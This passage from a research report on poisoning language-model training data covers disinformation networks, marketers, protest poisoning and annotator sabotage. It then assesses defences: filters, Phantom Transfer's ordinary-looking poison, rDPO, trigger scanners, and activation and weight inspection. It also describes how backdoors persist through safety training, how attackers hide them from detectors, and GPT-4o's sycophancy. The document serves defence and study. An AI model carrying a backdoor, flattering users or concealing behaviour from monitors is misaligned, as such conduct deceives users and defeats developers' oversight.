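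To show an effect on training, researchers would have to switch off search and compare a model trained before a claim appeared with one trained afterwards. Even then, they couldn't easily attribute the change to the Pravda network, because it mostly republishes other people's material. A model could have learned the same falsehood from the Russian state broadcaster RT, whose website has around 14 million visitors a month. So they would need a claim, or at least a distinctive wrong detail, that appeared only on Pravda sites. With an open model such as Olmo 3, they could also search the training data for it.

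### A think tank written for chatbots

A newer campaign seems to have had a clearer purpose. In October 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* summarised reports about the website of a supposed American think tank with Israeli funding. *The Guardian* had described the operation as an effort to make chatbots produce pro-Israel arguments. In nine days, the site published a hundred unsigned reports, 73 of them within two days, totalling more than half a million words. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, the Israeli government paid the advertising firm behind the site almost a million dollars through subcontracts.

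Half a million words is about 670,000 tokens, which is more than Souly and colleagues needed to plant a gibberish backdoor. But these reports compete with much more writing about Israel from other sources. The published figures measure the campaign's size and cost, and nobody has reported a change in any chatbot's weights.

Information that a chatbot takes in can become training data, but this isn't automatic, since the filters used for Olmo 3 rejected about 94% of the pages in the comment experiment. Columbia Journalism Review goes further, warning that a company keeps whatever its chatbot takes in forever and that this information becomes training data.

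### Marketers and their rivals

Marketers now write for chatbots, as they have long done for search engines. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* reports that brands have redesigned their websites and put more effort into Reddit and YouTube for this purpose. Rivals can plant bad reviews or false claims in the same places. Charlie Marchant, who runs the search marketing agency ExposureNinja, says competitors could pay for forum posts, comparison pages and sponsored articles that AI systems might later pick up.

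Practitioners disagree about how easily competitors can damage a brand's reputation in ChatGPT. Jordan Parkes of the research company ZeroClick Labs warns that they can damage it badly. Charlie Terry of the marketing agency CEEK considers this much harder than people assume, at least against established brands, because models combine many sources. Both run businesses that advise brands, and neither offers a measurement. Digiday doesn't name a brand that has suffered from such an attack.

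Terry's argument is much weaker for an obscure product like the Tarnwick, because a few forum posts could make up most of a model's training text about it. But the practitioners mostly talk about AI search, where a post can influence an answer without any training, and nobody seems to have traced a marketing campaign's effect on a model's weights.

Honest and dishonest posts are also hard to tell apart. A damaging review may come from a competitor or a disappointed customer, and the company has a reason to blame a competitor either way. Parkes reports that some brands respond by joining Reddit discussions to correct the record, hoping that models will pick up the correction. This adds more commercially motivated text to the same threads.

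### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly, to damage AI models or to discourage companies from collecting their work. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that wants to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading material. Some supporters want to flood the web with misleading AI-generated text. Artists use a tool called Nightshade, which alters their pictures in ways that people hardly notice but that harm image models trained on them.

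Poison Fountain applies the same idea to the text and code it gives to crawlers. But protesters who want to make models worse in general need many pages to get through curation. Reaching even 0.1% of a training set of 6 trillion tokens would take 6 million surviving pages of 1,000 tokens each. Scattered errors may also partly cancel out, because they don't all push the model towards the same wrong answer.

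TechRadar considers commercial chatbots hard to poison because their developers filter and review the data. It is more worried about specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. However, a protester can't add text to a hospital's records by publishing a web page, so the danger depends on how much of the specialised data comes from the open web.

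There is no published evidence that protest poisoning has made a commercial language model measurably worse. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because developers change the data, the training method and the size of the model at the same time. If the next version of a chatbot wrote worse code, the protesters could claim success, but any of these changes might be the cause.

### Paid annotators and data vendors

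Annotators and data vendors have the most direct access to preference labels, but there seems to be no confirmed public case of either falsifying labels to change a deployed chatbot. People paid by the task have a more ordinary reason to cheat, which is to finish faster.

Small-scale sabotage would be hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the clean reward model matched the original annotators' labels on only about 73% of pairs. If a developer checked each annotator's labels against such a model, someone who falsified every label would match it about 27% of the time and stand out immediately. Someone who falsified one label in twenty would match it about 70.7% of the time, and the developer would have to check roughly 1,500 of that person's labels to be reasonably sure that the difference from 73% wasn't chance.

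Such a cautious saboteur would achieve little alone. In a team of 100, an annotator who falsified one in twenty of their own labels would affect 0.05% of the dataset, a hundredth of the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed to plant a backdoor in a chatbot. A vendor could reach 5% by changing one label in twenty throughout the dataset. This could also make every annotator look equally reliable, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the tampering.

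Developers and vendors also have little reason to publicise the poisoning they catch. A developer can drop a bad batch of labels or end a contract without telling anyone, and an announcement would raise doubts about models already on sale. This discretion may explain the lack of public cases as much as the honesty of annotators does.

### Why confirmed cases are few

Outsiders can rarely examine the data used to train deployed models. Sadeddine and colleagues note that the European AI Act requires developers to publish information about their training data. This information may help a publisher find out whether a company has used its website, but it is unlikely to reveal 250 poisoned documents among billions unless it includes the data itself. Carlini and colleagues could search two public image datasets for poisoned domains, but nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run a similar search on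 the data behind ChatGPT or Gemini.

A backdoor also has no visible effect until somebody enters the trigger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, and that if it does, there is a 2% chance that someone will discover and report it within a year. After a year without reports, the chance that the model contains a backdoor is still 9.8%. If the suspected problem were constant flattery, which users would report in perhaps 95% of cases, a year without reports would reduce the chance to about 0.6%. A lack of reports is therefore strong evidence against conspicuous faults but very weak evidence against backdoors. It isn't evidence that hidden backdoors are common either, since it never raises the estimate.

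The known cases are an unrepresentative sample because they were easy to notice. Tay posted in public, GPT-4o gave flattering answers to millions of people, and several chatbots linked to the Pravda articles they had found. A successful attacker with a narrow aim would avoid attention, though one whose attack had failed might seek it to please a sponsor.

| Case | Who supplied what | Did the model's weights change? | Was there intent to manipulate? | How anyone knows |
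|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users supplied messages | Unclear, since many posts were echoes | Yes, according to Microsoft | Public posts and Microsoft's statements |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | ChatGPT users supplied votes | Yes, though the votes' share of the effect is unknown | None known | OpenAI's own account |
| Pravda network | A company in Crimea republishes articles in bulk | Not shown, since search can explain the links | Suspected from its output and low readership | Audits of chatbots and research on the websites |
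| Supposed think tank, 2026 | An advertising firm published a hundred reports | Not shown | Yes, according to press reports | Journalists and payment records |
| Marketers | Brands and possibly rivals supply posts, reviews and articles | Not shown | Yes for promotion, alleged for attacks on rivals | Interviews with practitioners |
| Protest poisoning, including Poison Fountain | Website owners and activists supply wrong text and code | Not shown | Yes, openly declared | The protesters' own statements and research on the tools |
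| Paid annotators and data vendors | They supply labels and example answers | No confirmed case of sabotage | No confirmed case | Developers and vendors would have to disclose it |

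## Tests of defences

Developers rarely know whether anyone has poisoned their data, so a useful defence has to work without that knowledge and without discarding too much clean data. Before training, developers can check where text came from and filter it. While collecting labels and votes, they can compare contributors with one another. Once they have a model, they can train it further or search it for hidden behaviour.

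### Provenance records

The US National Security Agency wrote the guidance *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends keeping a database of where each piece of data came from and how it changed afterwards. Each entry should carry a cryptographic signature, and nobody should be able to alter earlier entries unnoticed. Anyone who revises a dataset should sign the new version. The advice covers preference data as well as text.

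Signatures protect against tampering after collection. If annotators signed their labels, a vendor who later swapped one in twenty would invalidate the signatures on the swapped labels. But an annotator can sign a false label, and the seller of the Tarnwick can publish a false page under the company's own name. Integrity checks can also discard a lot of data. In one of the image datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, a strict hash check would have rejected most of the images that were still online.

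A crawled web page has no original version to compare it with, so the NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources. A developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes poisoning take more work, but it favours people who publish in bulk. The Pravda network, for example, has about 150 websites. A laboratory report on the Tarnwick might appear on only one, so a developer following this rule could accept the seller's claim and reject the evidence against it.

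### Limits on each source

Developers can also limit how many documents they take from one website. With a limit of ten, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents must spread them over at least 25 sites, which is only a minor obstacle. The limit hardly affects an attacker who posts comments, because those are already spread over other people's sites. A limit of ten would also leave only ten articles from Wikipedia, so developers would have to exempt large, trusted sites, and attackers would then concentrate on those.

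A limit set as a share of the data is even weaker against backdoors. If each site may supply at most 0.001% of a training set of 6 trillion tokens, it can still supply 60 million tokens, more than 140 times the amount that planted a gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Such a limit is more useful against attacks that depend on the share of the data that is poisoned.

### Filters and ordinary-looking poison

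Content filters work well on conspicuous poison. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, first tested two filters on a standard backdoor dataset in which every poisoned example contained an invented word. One filter looked for words that were unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset. The other used a language model to identify suspicious themes in a sample and then remove examples that matched them. Both filters caught all the poisoned examples. The word filter removed no clean examples, and the language model filter removed 6% of them.

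The researchers then made poisoned data that looked ordinary. They told a language model to admire a subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday instructions from a public dataset of 52,000. They checked the answers for hints of the subject with a list of search terms and another language model, and discarded every answer that either check flagged. The remaining answers included unit conversions and one-line definitions, and seemed unusual only in being short. Models trained on them began to name the subject when asked for their favourite religion, country or leader, while models trained on similar answers, written by a model that had not been told to admire the subject, almost never did.

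Phantom Transfer builds on subliminal learning, a 2025 finding that a model can pick up another model's preferences from unrelated data, such as strings of numbers. Subliminal learning had worked only between models with the same origin, but Phantom Transfer also works between different families, such as from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn similar associations between subjects and subtle patterns of wording, but they haven't identified the patterns.

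None of the word filters and judges caught more than 6% of this poison, even when the researchers gave them a clean version of the dataset or a full description of the attack. The word filters caught 4% to 5%, about what random removal would catch. The judge that didn't know about the attack did worse than random removal, flagging 7.8% of clean examples but at most 1.2% of poisoned ones. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, 10,000 of them poisoned, it would remove about 7,000 clean examples and at most 120 poisoned ones, raising the poison rate from 10% to 10.6%.

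The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the subject after training on the data that each defence left. Each figure comes from about 50 questions.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word filter with a clean version of the dataset | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
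| Classifier trained on samples of the same poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrase every answer with another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The classifier stopped only one of the four attacks, even with an advantage that no real developer would have. Paraphrasing lowered the average rate across GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini from 58% to 36%, still far above the near-zero rate of clean models. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing.

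Ordinary contributors would find this attack hard to use. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned, and in a version with a trigger, half were. When the researchers mixed poisoned and clean examples, the effect depended on the proportion that was poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered instead. A dataset publisher could poison a large enough proportion, but somebody who adds a few hundred examples to a large collection could not. A rule that no publisher may supply more than 5% of the example answers would therefore probably protect against this attack better than any of the filters.

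Filters can catch some hidden messages. In the same study, the researchers reconstructed two earlier attacks that hide information in harmless-looking answers, and a judge given the code removed all 1,035 encoded examples and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones. False claims about products are readable by anyone but, like the planted comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, they contain nothing that a filter would flag unless it checks facts.

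### Agreement between annotators

A preference label only records a choice, so it contains no text to filter. Developers can instead ask several people to judge the same pair of responses and compare their answers.

Suppose three annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps the majority's choice. If each annotator makes a mistake 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

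3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Suppose that the annotators make no honest mistakes, but 10% of them have agreed to favour the Tarnwick. If the developer picks the annotators for each pair at random from a large team, the conspirators get a majority on the same 2.8% of pairs about the filter. Agreement checks can therefore withstand a small conspiracy, as long as its members can't choose which pairs they judge.

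Rating people by their agreement with the majority can fail when chatbot users choose which answers to vote on. If three hired accounts are the only ones to vote on an answer about the Tarnwick, they agree perfectly, and an honest user who then votes against them will be marked down. The check also reduces the number of pairs that can be judged on the same budget to a third, because each pair needs three judgements.

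### Losses for noisy labels

Some training methods tolerate wrong labels without identifying them. One is rDPO, a version of DPO that needs an estimate ε of the share of wrong labels. Its loss is

L = [ (1 − ε) · L(recorded) − ε · L(swapped) ] / (1 − 2ε)

where L(recorded) is the ordinary DPO loss for the label in the dataset, and L(swapped) is the loss for the opposite label. If every label has the same chance ε of being wrong, the effects of the errors cancel, and the average loss is the one that correct labels would give.

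Coordinated labels don't fit this assumption. All the labels about the Tarnwick may be false, even though false labels make up far less than 1% of the whole dataset. The correction then makes matters worse, because it increases the pull of each label by ε/(1 − 2ε) (ignoring the factor β). With ε at 10%, a false label on two equally scored answers pulls with a strength of 0.625 instead of 0.5. Honest labels gain the same amount, but there are none on this subject. In tests by Fu and colleagues, rDPO did only slightly better than DPO against labels that attackers had swapped on purpose.

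Any method that relies on errors averaging out underestimates the effect of an organised group, because the group's errors all point in the same direction. If 100 people choose between two answers by tossing a coin, one answer typically ends up about ten votes ahead. If all 100 follow an instruction to choose the same answer, it ends up 100 votes ahead.

### Coordinated accounts and vote limits

Developers can look for coordinated activity, as He and colleagues did with fake GitHub stars, although their search excluded small purchases. A lower threshold would catch smaller campaigns but could also flag honest groups, such as a class who all star their teacher's project.

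Unlike the websites that collect the votes, developers can wait before using them. Most of the projects that He and colleagues flagged later disappeared from GitHub. A developer who holds votes back for a few months can discard votes for content that the website has since removed, but the training data will be older.

Limiting the number of votes counted from each account forces attackers to use more accounts. With a limit of five, the 200 votes in the main experiments by Hillel and colleagues would take 40 accounts. The limit also discards votes from honest users who vote often, and they may supply much of the data when few users vote. It gives little protection for an obscure product, because an attacker needs few votes.

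### The price of honest reporting

Full strategyproofness is expensive. As Kleine Buening and colleagues proved, it can cut average satisfaction to 1/k of the best possible with k labellers.

Their median method, which merely makes lying unprofitable beyond a small amount, costs less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its shortfall from the best possible model is at most

√(d/k) + κ · k · √(d/n)

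where d is the number of features that describe an answer and n is the number of comparisons from each labeller. The factor κ is larger when a labeller's comparisons tell the developer little about the answers that matter. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. If the developer doubles the number of labellers, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold. This is an upper limit, and the real cost may be lower.

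Other researchers have designed payment schemes in which annotators earn the most by labelling honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such schemes are often impractical. The schemes also wouldn't deter an annotator whom the Tarnwick's seller pays more.

### Further training and pruning

The best-known result on removing backdoors comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. A range of safety-training methods left the backdoors in place, according to a summary in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). One of these methods was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely rather than to drop the behaviour.

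Later results vary more. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* tested many kinds of further fine-tuning on agents with backdoors, and the outcomes ranged from complete removal of the backdoor to full persistence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input. This method improved removal without using any knowledge of the trigger. Developers can therefore try further training, but they can't assume it has worked.

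A cruder approach is to delete parts of the network, in the hope that the backdoor occupies only a small part. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with backdoors that switch off refusals or make answers hostile. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, reduced the success of the refusal backdoor from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of another kind of layer reduced it to 7%. But scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from about 58% to between 43% and 45%. Since guessing gives 25%, the models lost about two fifths of their lead over guessing. The hostile backdoor was harder to remove, and it worked more often after the researchers deleted 90% of the network, although the models then did no better than guessing on MMLU.

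### Searches for unknown triggers

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without knowing what they are or what they do. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the answer unusually predictable. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't need to recover it exactly.

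The scanner needs access to the weights, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's service. It also works best on backdoors with a fixed answer, and a backdoor that produces different insecure code each time is harder to find.

Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler search on part of a collection of roughly 800 poisoned models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each. They assumed a defender who knows which behaviour to worry about but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. Their search inserted each candidate trigger into about 150 test prompts and counted how often the behaviour appeared. The candidates were about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger.

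Adding the real trigger to the list makes the test easier than it sounds. This matters little for a one-token trigger, since a developer could try a model's whole vocabulary, but a phrase of several words has far too many possible combinations to try. The search also can't find a backdoor that has no trigger word, such as one that makes a model hostile whenever the conversation concerns a certain person, unless the defender already suspects that person.

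Many harmless-looking strings had the same effect as a trigger. In one model, 97% of the random candidates made it classify dangerous requests as safe, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another test, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger. Three searches used a more sophisticated method, adjusting a string step by step to make the bad behaviour more likely, but they found jailbreaks and never a planted trigger.

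Hughes and colleagues could separate most of these false hits from real triggers by measuring how strongly an input engages the weights behind the model's normal behaviour. Real triggers reduced this measure more than other strings did. Their results use a looser cut-off (0.80) than their method description (0.70), so the separation needs to be tested on new models.

### Inspection of activations and weights

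Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't contain the trigger, the public model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models thousands of other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

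The difference is greatest on prompts with the trigger, but it also rises on related subjects, which can help a defender find the backdoor. For one backdoor, the difference was 204 standard deviations above the ordinary level on prompts with the trigger and 3.7 on prompts that nearly matched it. For a backdoor that required two conditions at once, the figures were 7.0 and 3.7. The researchers also added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include some. A defender whose collection lacked such prompts might detect nothing.

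*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and compares the largest anomaly with those in clean models. The table compares these methods with direct questioning, in which Draganov and colleagues asked models about their favourite things and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed off.

| Method | Backdoors or behaviours tested | Found | False alarms |
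|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Triggers with a fixed answer | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Inspection of weights | Several designs, planted by fine-tuning | All | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Search through single tokens | Refusals, safety labels, hostile answers | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Up to 97% of random candidates |
| Comparison of activations | Eight backdoors, half of them made by other researchers | Related prompts ranked well above chance in all eight | Gives a ranking, not a verdict |
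| Direct questioning | Constant preference for a subject, no trigger | 100% of tests | 30% of tests on a clean model |

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports good figures for the scanner, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. If a company scanned 1,000 downloaded models and ten had a backdoor, the scanner would find about nine of them at the reported detection rate. With a false alarm rate of only 5%, it would also flag about 50 clean models.

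*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports two false alarms, both on clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. They show that a threshold can easily fail outside the conditions used to set it. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, but on Qwen, one of the three model families tested, the threshold depends on a single clean model. Direct questioning did much worse once the preference depended on a trigger, as one would expect.

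Inspection can be more accurate when the defender has found the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, and removing others suppressed the language switch. These were not necessarily the same features, so a developer who deleted only those that identified the trigger might leave the backdoor working.

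Developers can also monitor a model's activations while people use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with a more than 99% chance of rating a random bad case above a random good one. This figure doesn't give the false alarm rate at any particular threshold. Such a monitor could stop a harmful command even if nobody knows the trigger, but it has to run on every request.

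#### Attackers who try to hide

An attacker who controls the training can try to evade these methods by keeping a model's activations on ordinary prompts close to those of a clean model. Hughes and colleagues found that this cut the average success rate of backdoors designed to stop refusals from 39% to 9%. Backdoors for hostile answers still succeeded about 68% of the time, excluding a model that the procedure ruined. The experiment didn't test whether a detector would have missed the backdoors that survived. Haselhorst and colleagues report that a similar attempt couldn't hide a backdoor from their method without weakening the backdoor. Contributors who supply only text, labels or votes can't do this, because they don't control the training.

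Poison in pretraining data may be harder to find than the backdoors in these tests. The researchers planted those backdoors after pretraining and at high poison rates, mostly 10% in *ToxScreen* and about 5% in the models that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.007% or less of the training data. A model may memorise such rare documents less well, leaving Microsoft's scanner less to extract. Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning wouldn't reveal a backdoor planted during pretraining. And if two developers trained on the same poisoned web pages, both models might have the backdoor, so comparing their activations might show no difference.

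### Laws and official guidance

Laws and official guidance set goals but mostly leave the choice of method to developers. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require these systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but it doesn't specify a test or an acceptable failure rate. NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives developers and regulators common terms for attacks and countermeasures, but it is voluntary.

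The guidance from NSA and its partners is also voluntary and gives more practical detail. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It advises them to ask the suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no data known to be compromised. A supplier who has never looked for poison can truthfully sign such a certificate, so its value depends on how well the supplier searched. The agencies acknowledge that nobody can yet prescribe exact filtering methods for web data and call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

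Some of the agencies' advice fits the newer evidence poorly. They recommend adding clean data to dilute a small amount of poison. This should help where the poison rate matters, as it does for Phantom Transfer, but it does little against most backdoors. They also suggest combining several models so that one poisoned model can't determine the answer, but models trained on the same crawl may share the poison.

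Under the guidance, operators should watch for sudden, large changes in performance to distinguish an attack from the gradual ageing of a model. That would have helped detect the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but not a dormant backdoor or a false claim about one water filter.
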